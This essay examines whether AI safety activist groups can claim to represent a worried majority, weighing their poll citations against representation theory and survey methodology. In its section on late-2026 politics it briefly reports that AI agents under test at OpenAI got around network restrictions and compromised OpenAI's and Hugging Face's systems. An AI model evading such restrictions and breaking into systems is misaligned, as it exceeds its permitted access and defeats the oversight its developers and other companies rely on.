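# Whether AI safety activists can speak for a worried majority

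## The activists, their demands and the polls they cite

AI safety activists are organized groups that publicly campaign for limits on advanced artificial intelligence because they fear a catastrophe or the loss of human control. They drew wide attention in early 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a think tank founded in 2014, published an open letter asking developers to pause training any model more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest, for six months. AI developers largely ignored the letter, according to Axios' *AI leaders push to pause superintelligence*.

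The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of likely American voters, found that 56% are more concerned than excited about the growth of AI, while 18% are more excited than concerned. Activists cite figures like these to argue that they are asking for what most people already want. But nobody elected the activists, and people don't join a campaign by answering a survey question.

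### A pause, a ban and mandatory standards

The activists' demands differ a good deal. A pause would stop work on systems above some level of capability until its advocates' conditions are met. A ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that outdoes humans at almost every mental task, would forbid developing it but leave today's systems alone. Mandatory standards would let development continue but legally require companies to adopt tests and safeguards.

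PauseAI is the closest thing the field has to a membership movement. Its volunteers, organized in national chapters, march, hand out leaflets and write to their representatives. PauseAI (2024) proposes to stop the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 until developers know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. A system would count as more powerful if it had over 10¹² parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), took over 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, or seemed likely to exceed GPT-4's abilities. The leading models of 2026 are well past GPT-4, so the pause would halt current work. PauseAI wants the United States to start at once, but it accepts that no country will hold back for long while its rivals carry on, so it asks for a treaty among all members of the United Nations, with an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It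 also accepts that safe training may prove impossible, in which case the pause would never end. The PauseAI organizer Holly Elmore has defended the treaty partly on democratic grounds, arguing in *Pause World* that even a deal between the United States and China alone would represent the Earth's people better than the present race does.

ControlAI campaigns for an international ban on superintelligence. Its paid staff meet legislators one by one, explain why they think superintelligence could cause human extinction, and ask each legislator to support a public statement. Miotti, Amadori and Alfour, in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, liken the method to a company's sales funnel ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence). By August 2026 the group had briefed more than 400 lawmakers in four countries and counted over 125 British lawmakers as supporters, according to its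 home page, *Superintelligent AI*. ControlAI also helps members of the public write to their representatives, but Miotti and colleagues consider a vague dislike of AI insufficient and "sometimes actively harmful". They think only a specific fear of extinction will hold politicians to such a demanding policy. By that standard, a poll that records general unease is weak evidence of the support they need.

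The Future of Life Institute, which combines research with campaigning, published a statement in October 2025 with more than 800 signatures. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers will do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Steve Bannon and Prince Harry, and they did not all describe the demand in the same way. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and described it as a requirement for adequate safety measures. The buy-in condition is unusual because it makes the demand depend partly on public opinion, so if a large majority came to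 support superintelligence, one of the two conditions for lifting the prohibition would be met.

The AI Policy Institute describes its work as independent research and polling, while TIME described it in July 2024 as a nonprofit that advocates "a more cautious path" in AI development. Its 2026 survey focuses on mandatory standards, and it reports that voters prefer them to an outright ban by 66% to 21%. Its director, Daniel Colson, had already told TIME that, as he read the polling, "stopping AI development is not seen as an option". The institute therefore reads public opinion as favouring a milder policy than the other three groups are asking for.

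The groups do cooperate. PauseAI, ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute all endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), alongside trade unions and religious organizations. Newer campaigns have their own demands and partners. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* calls for a freeze and lists the climate group Sunrise Movement and the union National Nurses United among its partners. In October 2026, protesters at OpenAI's headquarters demanded a freeze and called on Congress to regulate AI, according to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026).

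### How the groups invoke the public

PauseAI wrote in October 2024 that the American public "strongly supports a pause", and linked to polls with figures of 64% and 69%. In January 2025 YouGov surveyed 2,344 British adults for ControlAI, whose *2025 Poll Results* (2025) calls the outcome "this public mandate". On 19 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute wrote in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), a summary of its own poll of 2,000 US adults, that the public's preference for strong oversight "signals a clear mandate for policymakers and industry leaders". Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, went further in a press release a few days later, saying that nobody building these systems had asked humanity whether this was OK: "We did – and they think it's unacceptable."

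In politics, a mandate is authority to carry out a particular policy, and it normally comes from a vote. No vote was held here, and the policies described are less specific than the word suggests. ControlAI claimed a mandate for "surgical, targeted" regulation of the most capable systems. Among the measures it lists, a prohibition on AI becoming smarter than humans is the closest to its present campaign and was the least popular, at 60%. The Future of Life Institute claimed a mandate for policymakers and companies to "advance cautiously and responsibly", three days before it launched its call for a prohibition.

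Some poll figures also change when activists turn them into slogans. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said in the press release that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He appears to have subtracted the 5% who favoured fast, unregulated development from 100%, which counts everyone else as opposed, including anyone who had no opinion. The institute's figure of 64% against developing superhuman AI under present conditions is sounder, but it combines those who answered "not until proven safe" with those who answered "never". Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* gives the figure for "never" as 30%, which leaves about 34% for "not until proven safe".

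### What a reader needs to know about polls

Pollsters question one or two thousand people to infer what millions think. The inference is most reliable when respondents are chosen at random, so that everyone in the population has a known probability of selection. Many commercial polls instead use opt-in panels of people who have signed up to answer surveys online, often for a small reward. The AI Policy Institute recruited its 1,007 likely voters from such panels over two days in June 2026. People who volunteer for surveys may differ from people who don't, and the difference could matter on a question about technology.

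Pollsters correct for part of this by weighting. If men make up 49% of the population but 40% of the sample, the pollster counts each man's answer as 49/40, or about 1.2 answers, and each woman's as about 0.85. The AI Policy Institute weights on gender, race and ethnicity, education, age and vote in 2024. Weighting corrects imbalances in those traits and anything correlated with them, but not in other traits the pollster never measured, such as how much time a person spends online. The institute replies that it paid YouGov in 2023 to repeat some of its questions with identical wording, and the results matched closely. This is somewhat reassuring, but YouGov also relies on a panel of volunteers, so the test compared one such panel with another.

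A poll's margin of error reflects chance differences between a random sample and the population. For a random sample of *n* people and an evenly split opinion, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(0.25/*n*), which for 1,007 people is 3.1 percentage points. The AI Policy Institute reports 4.2, presumably because weighting counts some answers more than others, which reduces precision; a random sample of only about 540 people would have the same margin. Sampling error hardly matters for the large majorities that activists cite. When 86% of voters want a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems and 6% don't, no plausible sampling error would reverse the result. It matters more when comparing subgroups. The gap between Democrats (88%) and Republicans (83%) on that question could easily be noise, since the sample included only about 339 Republicans. The margin covers only sampling error,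 so a poll with a small margin can still mislead if its question is badly worded.

Most of the trouble with these polls comes from their wording. Agree/disagree questions have respondents accept or reject a single statement. In one such question, the AI Policy Institute found that 82% agreed companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control. This format tends to inflate support because some people agree with almost any reasonable-sounding statement, and because respondents aren't reminded of drawbacks or alternatives.

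A forced-choice question makes respondents pick between stated options, so support for one option can depend on the alternative. When the institute asked voters to choose between banning local data centers and allowing them with no AI-specific rules, 57% chose the ban. When the alternative was allowing data centers with safety, security and worker protections, 38% chose the identically worded ban. Neither figure is the true level of support for a ban. A forced choice can also be lopsided if one option is hard to defend. The "no regulation" option in the institute's survey put all responsibility for illegal activity on users, and 8% chose it.

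Poll results also depend on which answers people can choose. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked a nationally representative sample of 1,330 citizens about new data-center construction in their area, with a neutral option. It found 49% opposed, 21% in favour and 30% neutral. Without the neutral option, many of the 30% would have chosen a side.

The polls also cover different populations. The AI Policy Institute surveys likely voters, while the other two groups surveyed adults in general, ControlAI in Britain and the Future of Life Institute in the United States. The Future of Life Institute gave its respondents short descriptions of "expert-level" and "superhuman" AI. This makes the answers more meaningful, since people knew what the question was about, but it also means that respondents had just read the institute's definitions when they answered.

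### The politics of late 2026

Recent events have made the dispute over survey methods matter for policy. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing got around network restrictions and compromised parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slower pace in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said he agreed. President Trump did not agree. His administration treats AI as a race against China, and company executives promised him over lunch that they would "self-police", according to Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*. His Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing of new models before their release,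 according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had by then introduced bills to pause the training of large models until a new federal department had safety rules in place, and to ban superintelligence. On 3 November the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and a day later Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause, regulation and a ban as the party's first order of business. The Sanders and Casar bills are still in committee.

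The midterms gave activists election results to cite as well as polls. Voters in communities across the country decided roughly 45 ballot measures on data centers and passed about 33 restrictive ones. But Landes (2026), in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control*, argues that these voters were thinking mainly of utility bills, noise and strained infrastructure, and that their backlash "does not automatically translate into consensus on frontier-model prohibitions". A year earlier, Axios wrote that "AI 'doomers' have lost their foothold with U.S. policymakers", but the midterms have made that assessment out of date, at least in Congress.

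The protests are small enough to invite a harsher charge, that a donor-funded minority is claiming to speak for a majority. The London march in February 2026 drew just over 300 people and another in November drew hundreds. About 150 gathered outside OpenAI's offices in San Francisco that month to ask for a treaty between the United States and China, according to an Agence France-Presse report in enikos.gr's *Stop The AI Race*. One of them, a Berkeley student, granted that people might hear the movement as a whisper. ControlAI's leaders also see the danger. Miotti and colleagues write that if everyone making the demand belongs to a small faction, "the faction will be ignored".

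Most people who hold a political opinion never march for it, so small crowds don't refute the polls. But they leave the activists dependent on survey answers to show that anyone supports them. This raises two questions. The first is whether most people want what these groups say they want. The second is whether the groups are entitled to speak for that majority, since someone can correctly report what a majority thinks without having any standing to speak in its name.

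## What it means to claim to speak for others

In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the political theorist Hanna Pitkin wrote that representing means "acting in the interest of the represented, in a manner responsive to them". This is the standard modern definition of political representation, and it doesn't mention elections. Pitkin recognized that the word also refers to a formal arrangement, in which voters authorize someone beforehand or hold them to account afterwards, but she thought this missed the substance of the activity. A legislator who wins her seat and then neglects her district has the authority to vote on its behalf, but in Pitkin's sense she hardly represents it.

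An activist could act in people's interests, as this definition requires, without being responsive to them. If superintelligence would kill everyone, a group that campaigns to stop it is acting in everyone's interest, including that of people who have never heard of the group. Whether the group is responsive depends on what it does when those people disagree with it. Pitkin assumed that people normally want what is good for them. The philosopher Thomas Fossen, in *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation*, reads her as giving neither side the final say when they don't. On that reading, activists who learn that voters prefer safety standards to a ban may keep arguing for a ban, but they have to treat the disagreement as a reason to question their own view of the voters' interests.

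In *The Representative Claim* (2006), the political theorist Michael Saward objects that Pitkin takes the people and their interests as given and asks only how well the representative serves them. Anyone who speaks for a group has to describe it first, and there is always more than one way to do so. As Saward put it in *What's going on in representation?*, a short essay for a general audience, "To claim to speak for someone is also to speak about them". Politicians call their constituents hard-working, patriotic, worried or angry. A politician who speaks for "hard-pressed hard-working families" mentions their work and their pressures but leaves out their leisure and their resilience.

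How people are described matters in the AI debate because someone chose to call the majority "worried." The word may well be accurate, but those people are also many other things.

### A claim in five parts

Saward studies the claims people make about representation, and he divides each claim into five parts. A maker tells an audience that a subject, which is some person or thing, stands for an object, which is the constituency as the maker describes it. The fifth part, the referent, is the people themselves, including everything the description leaves out. In one of Saward's examples, anti-globalization protesters in Genoa (makers) claimed to western governments (audience) that they and their movements (subjects) represented the oppressed and downtrodden (object). The referent would be the world's actual poor, few of whom were in Genoa. The maker and the subject can also be different people,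 as when someone claims that the singer Bono symbolizes the needs of indebted countries.

The title of the AI Policy Institute's 2026 report, *The AI Safety Majority*, is a claim of this kind. The institute is the maker. The subject is best understood as the survey sample, because the institute doesn't say that it represents anyone itself, but uses the weighted answers of 1,007 people to stand in for those of the whole electorate. The object is "the AI safety majority", a single, named body of voters with a shared preference. The referent is America's likely voters, most of whom have presumably never thought of themselves as belonging to such a body.

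The same answers would have supported other titles. An industry group could have published them as "The Majority Against an AI Ban", since voters preferred standards to a ban by about three to one. A sociologist might have chosen "The AI Age Gap", because concern was far higher among the old than among the young. Neither title would be false, but each would give a legislator a different idea of what voters want.

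The AI Policy Institute says its audience is policymakers, the media and the public, so the public is both the group it describes and part of its audience. Saward thinks this is typical. People who claim to speak for others want their listeners to recognize themselves in the description, so a voter who reads about the AI safety majority may conclude that she belongs to it.

Calling these voters *the* majority also implies that they are the same people from one question to the next. The institute explicitly claims that "the same majority" prefers binding oversight across the survey's framings, but its published totals don't establish this. On each of its eight questions about federal oversight, between 22% and 41% of voters did not choose the oversight option. Those shares add up to far more than 100%, so it is arithmetically possible that nobody chose oversight all eight times. The overlap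 is surely large, since people who favour one kind of oversight tend to favour others, but the totals don't show how large.

The AI Policy Institute has stronger evidence of a majority on its three statements about keeping AI under human control. The shares who did not agree were 14%, 16% and 18%. Even if these groups did not overlap, they would total 48%, so at least 52% of the sample agreed with all three statements, provided that every respondent answered every question. Agree/disagree questions may have inflated that majority, however. The institute is more careful in the web version of the report than in the title, and concedes there that "the size of the oversight majority depends on the question".

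Fossen thinks Saward's scheme conflates two meanings of "represent". A lawyer represents her client, which is a relation between two people. In her closing statement she also represents her client *as* an innocent bystander, which adds a third element, the characterization. Fossen calls a claim that someone has the role of representative a "status attribution", and a description of what people are like or want a "substantive portrayal". Either can be challenged without the other. The spokesperson of a retirees' association might say that she speaks for the elderly, who deserve their pensions. One opponent may ask who she is to speak for them, and another may accept her role but reply that the elderly have done rather well already.

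By this distinction, *The AI Safety Majority* only portrays voters. The institute describes them as a majority for AI safety and claims no status for itself. An activist who says "we speak for the AI safety majority" does claim a status. That is a new claim with a different maker and subject, and only the object stays the same. The survey is evidence for the description of the voters, but not for the activist's claim to speak for them.

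### Reading back and silencing

Saward insists that the people a representative claim is about can always dispute it. He calls this "reading back" and gives the example "who are you to tell me what I want?" Fossen separates two forms of this. Someone may say "I'm not one of you", which denies that the claim is about her, or "that's not who we are", which accepts that it is about her but rejects the description. A voter who is excited about AI might give the first answer to talk of an AI safety majority. A voter who is worried about her job might give the second if activists cited her worry in support of a treaty against human extinction. The second answer would hurt the activists more, because it comes from someone they had counted as a supporter.

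People can accept or reject a claim about them only if it reaches them. Survey respondents are anonymous, and most voters never see a report written for policymakers. If few of them object, they may agree, but they may equally be unaware that anyone has described them.

Saward argues that speaking for a group can also silence it. The speaker can take over the group's voice, make its absence seem normal, and give a tool to elites with better access to institutions. A legislator who has met the AI Policy Institute might feel that she has heard from worried voters, when she has heard from a polling organization. But Saward doesn't think such claims always silence people. They can also draw attention to neglected interests and give people a public identity that they can use to answer back. Without a survey, the legislator might never have thought about her constituents' worries.

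How much a claim to speak for others silences them depends partly on whether the speaker acknowledges their disagreements. At the London march of February 2026, Maxime Fournes, the chief executive of PauseAI Global, told the protesters "We do not agree on everything" and listed their concerns as safety, ethics, labor, democracy, art and human dignity, according to Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'*. He said that they had all reached the same conclusion, to slow down, and that when so many different people agree, "maybe it's time to listen". A protester who came because of artists' livelihoods could still recognize her own reason in that speech. But the protesters' agreement is weak evidence about the wider public, because people who opposed slowing down had no reason to come.

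### Who "us" is

In November 2025, PauseAI reportedly posted that politicians should "listen to us". The phrase can mean at least three things, and each needs a very different kind of support.

If "us" means PauseAI and its members, the post is an ordinary petition. Any group of citizens can ask politicians to listen, and it needs no poll to do so. If "us" means the public, PauseAI is claiming that politicians who hear from it are hearing from the public. That claim is a status attribution and needs a good deal of justification. Fossen describes a third possibility. Someone who says "we" may be inviting others to join a group that she hopes will form, speaking as one member without claiming to represent it. On this reading, the post is a kind of recruitment and should be judged by whether people join.

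A group can be on the same side as the public without being entitled to speak for it. PauseAI's *We screened an AI safety documentary in Parliament* describes the fight over SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill that the state's governor vetoed, as one in which AI lobbyists faced both the state's legislature and "the majority of the public". A group that sees the conflict this way can easily move from using "us" to mean the campaigners to using it to mean everyone who isn't a lobbyist. But by PauseAI's own account the legislature was on the public's side too, and its members had a stronger claim to speak for the public because they had won elections.

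Saward points out that a single sentence can make several claims at once, and that speakers sometimes exploit this. We need not suspect PauseAI of doing so deliberately, since any three-word slogan will be ambiguous. In practice, though, the ambiguity protects the slogan from criticism. If a critic objects that PauseAI has no authority to speak for the public, its defenders can answer that it was only asking to be heard. A politician who receives such a demand can reasonably ask whether the group is claiming to speak for the public or only asking to be heard.

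### Four claims and what each must prove

Activists make four different claims about the public, listed here from the least authority asserted to the most: that most people are worried, that nobody consented to this technology, that activists speak for the worried, and that activists have a mandate. Much of the dispute over whether activists speak for the public comes from treating these claims as one.

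A speaker who says "Most people are worried" is portraying the public. To establish the claim, she needs a sound sample, fairly worded questions, and some reason to think the answers reflect views people actually hold. She doesn't need any standing of her own, and the claim would be just as true or false if the head of an AI company made it.

"Nobody consented to this technology" is a different claim from "most people are worried about it", because people could vote for a technology that worries them or welcome one they were never asked about. The speaker has to show both that consent is missing and that developers needed it. The second is harder to show, because people didn't give advance consent to the car or the internet either. Legislatures could also have stopped AI development and have mostly let it continue. Activists can answer that a legislature's failure to act isn't a decision,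 that using a chatbot isn't agreeing to superintelligence, and that the risk also falls on people who don't use AI. Polls can't settle these arguments, because they are about political morality.

The Future of Life Institute's 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* opens with "We call for a prohibition", where "we" means the signatories. It makes a scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in" conditions for lifting that prohibition. Its stated aim is to create common knowledge of how many "experts and public figures" oppose a rush to superintelligence. The signatories say that the public must consent before anyone goes ahead, but they don't claim to speak for the public.

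Saying that superintelligence lacks strong public buy-in is a much weaker claim than saying that the public is on the signatories' side. Suppose that 40% of people favoured developing superintelligence, 35% opposed it and 25% had no opinion. There would be no strong buy-in in any ordinary sense, but there would be no majority against development either. Opposition from more than half of the public would show that strong buy-in is missing, but it is not required. The signatories can count undecided people among those who have not bought in without claiming that they are worried.

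The distinction also makes Max Tegmark's slogan that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence partly defensible. The slogan is misleading as a count of opponents, but it is hard to fault as evidence that the present race lacks strong public support, since people with no opinion haven't endorsed the race.

Asserting so little weakens the signatories' case. They move from a modest fact to a very large demand by treating prohibition as the default, and a critic can reply that the public hasn't consented to a prohibition either. The natural answer is that a prohibition can be lifted later, whereas a catastrophe can't be undone. Prince Harry, one of the signatories, said "There is no second chance." But that answer persuades only people who already think the danger is serious, so the argument from consent depends on the argument from risk.

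The press release that accompanied the statement keeps less strictly to the claim about consent. It quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who wanted the public to have "a much stronger say" in such decisions, which fits that claim. But it also quotes the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, who said that "most people don't want" AI that imitates humans, grooms children and makes fortunes from advertising. This is a claim about what the majority thinks, and about a rather different set of worries. Anthony Aguirre made both kinds of claim. He complained that AI developers had not asked humanity, which is about consent, then added, "We did – and they think it's unacceptable", which is about humanity's opinion, although the institute had polled only Americans. As Hardin reports it, the remark also presents the institute as the body that consulted humanity and reported its answer, which is close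 to claiming a status.

A speaker who says "We speak for the worried" openly claims to represent them. Besides showing that worried people exist, she must show that she expresses their worry faithfully, that she responds when they object, and that they accept her in the role or can refuse her. Bono made such a claim in 2004, when he said that he represented many people in Africa who had no voice. He admitted that they hadn't asked him to, and added that he hoped they were glad. Simon Thompson (2012), in *Making Representations*, argues that hoping is not enough and that Bono should first ask whether these people could speak for themselves. If they can't, he should consider helping them become able to. He should speak for them only if that fails, and should then find out whether they are glad of it and whether they like how he portrays them.

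Thompson's first question is harder for AI safety activists to answer because American and British voters can speak for themselves and regularly do. ControlAI's tools for writing to representatives look better by this standard than its briefings of lawmakers, since the people who use the tools send their own letters. Polls only partly help with the last question. A voter who tells a pollster that she wants an off switch on powerful AI hasn't said whether she wants PauseAI or ControlAI to represent her, although a pollster could easily ask.

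"We have a mandate" is the strongest of the four claims. It requires a particular policy, a particular holder, and a procedure in which people know they are conferring authority. A survey is not such a procedure, because respondents believe they are only giving an opinion. Nearly everyone else also has no chance to take part, whereas any eligible voter can vote in an election. It is also unclear who would hold the mandates that activists have announced. When the Future of Life Institute wrote of "a clear mandate for policymakers and industry leaders", it gave the mandate to the people it was trying to influence. The sentence makes more sense as a forceful way of telling them what the majority wants. In that case "mandate" is the wrong word, and the claim requires the same evidence as any claim about a majority preference.

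### Whether a claim can create its own constituency

Many theorists of representation think that claims to speak for a group change the group as well as describe it. On this view, it is too simple to treat the worried majority as something that already exists, which activists describe well or badly. Saward quotes the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who wrote that it is "more or less just as true" to say that the spokesperson creates the group as to say that the group creates the spokesperson. The political theorist Lisa Disch argues that representatives and the people they represent shape each other. She concludes that if politicians help to form their voters' preferences, those preferences can't serve as an independent standard for judging the politicians.

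A political constituency can be real even if it formed recently. Few people in Britain identified strongly as "Brexiters" or "Remainers" before the 2016 referendum, but three years later many felt these identities more strongly than their attachment to a party, according to the Political Studies Association's *Good and Bad Representative Claims*. This doesn't show that claims to speak for a group can create such identities on their own, since the referendum itself made every voter take a side.

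Some AI safety activists openly set out to build the constituency they speak for. The founder of Evitable, a new campaign organization, writes in *AI is not inevitable* that polls show most people don't want superintelligence, but also that people don't realize how bad the situation is. Evitable's mission is to "inform and organize the public". It isn't dishonest to report a majority while trying to create one, but the majority in the polls is not yet the informed, organized public that Evitable hopes for.

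If claims create their constituencies, however, it seems that no claim could be false. An activist whose majority didn't exist could always say that she hadn't finished creating it. The Norwegian terrorist Anders Behring Breivik told a court that he represented a Norwegian and European resistance movement, and a theory on which saying so made it true would be absurd. Saward answers that a claim also needs an audience to accept it. In the British election of 2005, the Conservative leader Michael Howard portrayed the public as deeply concerned about immigration, and in Saward's view the vote didn't support that portrayal. This shows how a claim can fail to win acceptance, which isn't the same as being false, since people may accept a flattering description that is wrong or ignore an accurate one. Saward also warns against holding political claims to a strong standard of truth, which leaves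 his theory open to the objection.

Fossen has a better reply. To portray someone as something, a speaker has to pick out whom she is talking about and characterize them. The people she picks out are logically prior to her description, even if it later changes them. Fossen imagines an insecure king who sees a portrait of himself as majestic, gains confidence, and becomes majestic. The portrait helped make him majestic, but it already depicted him before he became majestic. Thompson had suggested that Saward could drop the referent and speak only of rival interpretations. Fossen answers that interpretations are rivals only if they are about the same thing, and that thing is the referent.

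This explains how two claims about the public can contradict each other, but it doesn't give a way to decide between them. Fossen says explicitly that we can't check a representation against its referent as we would check a copy against an original. That seems right for a group's deeper interests or identity, because nobody can observe those directly. Opinions at a given time are easier to check. If an activist says in June 2026 that most voters want a ban on superintelligence, the claim is about voters in June 2026, and it can be false then even if her campaign makes it true by 2028. So the theory that claims create constituencies does little to protect "most people are worried" from being refuted. It matters more for "we speak for the worried", because making that claim may create a group of people who see themselves as sharing a cause and accept someone as its voice.

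Activists don't necessarily disqualify themselves as representatives by changing people's minds. Fossen interprets Pitkin's demand for responsiveness as a rule about justification. A representative and the people she represents may influence each other, but only she has to justify her actions by the other's interests. Disch proposes a similar test for whole political systems, based on how far they provoke objections from the people represented and take those objections into account. By these standards, ControlAI may try to persuade the public that superintelligence threatens everyone's life, and may cite the people it persuades as supporters. It would fail if it kept telling legislators that the public wants a ban after learning that most voters preferred something milder.

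## When an unvoiced opinion counts as an opinion

Most of the evidence that the public is worried about AI comes from people who said nothing on the subject until a pollster asked them. In July 2023 YouGov surveyed 1,001 American voters for the AI Policy Institute. According to the institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*, 72% preferred to slow down AI development and 8% to speed it up. Vox wrote that Americans were "clearly voicing their wish" for a slowdown, but the respondents had only answered an online questionnaire. Calling them a latent majority, meaning one whose members share a view that most of them haven't voiced or acted on, assumes that they had the view before anyone asked.

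### Three meanings of "latent"

A person may hold a view but keep it to herself because she thinks speaking up is pointless or believes that nobody agrees with her. Or she may have no view yet but be disposed to form a particular one if something happens. The political scientist V. O. Key described this kind of latent opinion in *Public Opinion and American Democracy* (1961). He thought politicians worry less about what voters think of a policy today than about what voters would think if it failed and a rival pointed that out. He therefore thought that opinions nobody has formed yet can restrain a government. Finally, a person may have neither a view nor a disposition to form one, and answer only because the interviewer expects it. The political scientist Philip Converse called such answers non-attitudes.

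An activist who voices a view that people already hold is telling politicians what those people would say themselves. If people are only disposed to form that view, she is predicting what they would think, and her prediction may be a good one. If the survey question itself produced their answer, they had no view for her to voice.

Each reading predicts something different. People who held a view before the interview should give much the same answer months later, and stick to it when the questionnaire offers "not sure" or the pollster rephrases the question. People with only a disposition may be unsure or inconsistent at first, but their answers should mostly shift in the same direction once a relevant event reaches them. If the question produced the answers, people interviewed twice will change their answers in all directions with no event to explain it, and many will choose "not sure" when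 they can.

### How a question can produce an answer

In *Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs* (1980), George Bishop and colleagues asked Cincinnati-area residents whether the "1975 Public Affairs Act" should be repealed. There was no such act, but about a third gave an opinion. When interviewers began by asking whether people had an opinion, the share fell to a tenth or less. The Washington Post repeated the question nationally in 1995, and 43% gave an opinion. That rose to just over half when interviewers attributed the repeal proposal to President Clinton or to the Republicans in Congress, which suggests that many respondents were guessing what the act was from whatever clues they had.

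AI exists, so the experiment doesn't apply to it directly. But it does show that a low rate of "don't know" answers is poor evidence of real opinions if respondents had to volunteer that answer.

*The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (Converse, 1964) used interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical policy question, only about thirteen people in twenty took the same side in successive interviews, when ten would have done so by chance. The clearest case was a question about whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. People's answers four years apart matched about as well as their answers two years apart, though they would have matched less well if people had been gradually changing their minds. Converse concluded that a small group had firm views and that everyone else was answering more or less at random.

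Christopher Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, objected that a vague question would produce the same pattern even if everyone had a firm view, because people would interpret it differently each time. When he corrected statistically for this error, the underlying attitudes looked very stable. The disagreement is hard to settle because vague questions and undecided respondents produce similar data.

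John Zaller, in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), rejected the assumption that people carry a single finished opinion on each issue. In his model, people receive arguments and images from the news and those around them, and those who pay attention to politics receive more. They accept some and reject others, but can reject what conflicts with their values only if they notice the conflict. When an interviewer asks a question, they average whichever accepted considerations come to mind. A woman who has heard that AI finds new drugs and that it will take her son's job may sound hopeful on Monday and worried on Friday, depending on what she last read. Her answers aren't random, even though she has no single opinion on the issue. Zaller's model blurs the line between a disposition and a product of the question, because the question affects which of her real considerations a person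 consults.

### Whether answers about AI are stable

The best test would be to apply Converse's method to AI, and a version of it exists. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports interviews with the same 1,241 American adults in February–March and again in June–July. Their answers about whether AI's impact on the country over the next ten years would be positive or negative had a correlation of 0.64 between the two rounds. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept the same relative position, and 0 would mean that the first answers did not help predict the second. Their reports of how often they used AI, a behaviour, were hardly more consistent, at 0.66.

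The figure can be translated into Converse's terms. Suppose a share *p* of respondents always repeat their answer, while the rest answer at random each time, with the same average and spread as the others. The correlation between the two interviews then equals *p*. On that model, 64% of those who gave a rating both times had a stable opinion. Only 1,089 of the 1,241 panelists gave two ratings, presumably because the others were unsure at least once, so the stable share of the whole panel is about 56%. Converse's correlations on policy issues ran from roughly 0.3 to 0.45. The comparison makes opinions about AI look somewhat too stable, since he waited two years between interviews, not four months, and used a different measure of correlation. If Achen is right about vague questions, however, 56% is too low.

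Many Americans therefore seem to hold a real opinion about AI's impact, though not always a worried one. In the summer interviews, 39% expected a negative impact, 18% a positive one and 35% an equal mixture, and a person who answers "equal" twice also counts as stable. The Annenberg Public Policy Center also found that 68% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. That is closer to what activists claim, but the center published no correlation for that question.

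The same interviews contain a good example of Key's latent opinion. Opposition to building new data centers in respondents' own areas rose from 49% to 61% in about four months, and strong opposition rose from 31% to 44%. Random answers would largely have cancelled out instead of shifting in one direction. People were responding to something, most likely local disputes over actual projects.

"Don't know" rates suggest that people have real opinions on general questions and weaker ones on specific questions. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 33% were not sure whether the federal government or the states should lead on regulation, and 30% could not say how AI would affect competition with China. Only 7% were unsure about jobs and 8% about privacy. Respondents also distinguished between subjects, with 57% expecting AI to help medical research and 69% expecting it to harm privacy. People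 who were merely obliging the interviewer, or expressing a general dislike of technology, would probably not answer so selectively.

Two surveys suggest that few people who say AI is developing "too fast" do so only because they have no way to say they don't know. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a February survey by a nonpartisan polling organization, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly, 19% said the pace was about right, 2% said too slowly, and 16% chose "not sure". AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults in late September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% said too fast and 8% too slow. The Los Angeles Times' story on the same poll, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, gives 27% for "about right", which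 leaves almost nobody undecided. If people without a view had spread evenly across the options in September, "too fast" should have gained several points. It gained one, while the other two answers gained fourteen between them. The comparison is only suggestive, because the wording differed and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face between the two surveys.

People's answers look much less solid on extinction, the risk that most concerns AI safety activists. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) reviews that year's polls and reports that the median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 1% in one survey and 15% in another. A fifteenfold difference between two framings is about what one would expect if few respondents had ever thought of a number. An activist can therefore say with some confidence that people think AI is moving too fast, but she should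 be wary of citing any figure for how likely they think it is to cause extinction.

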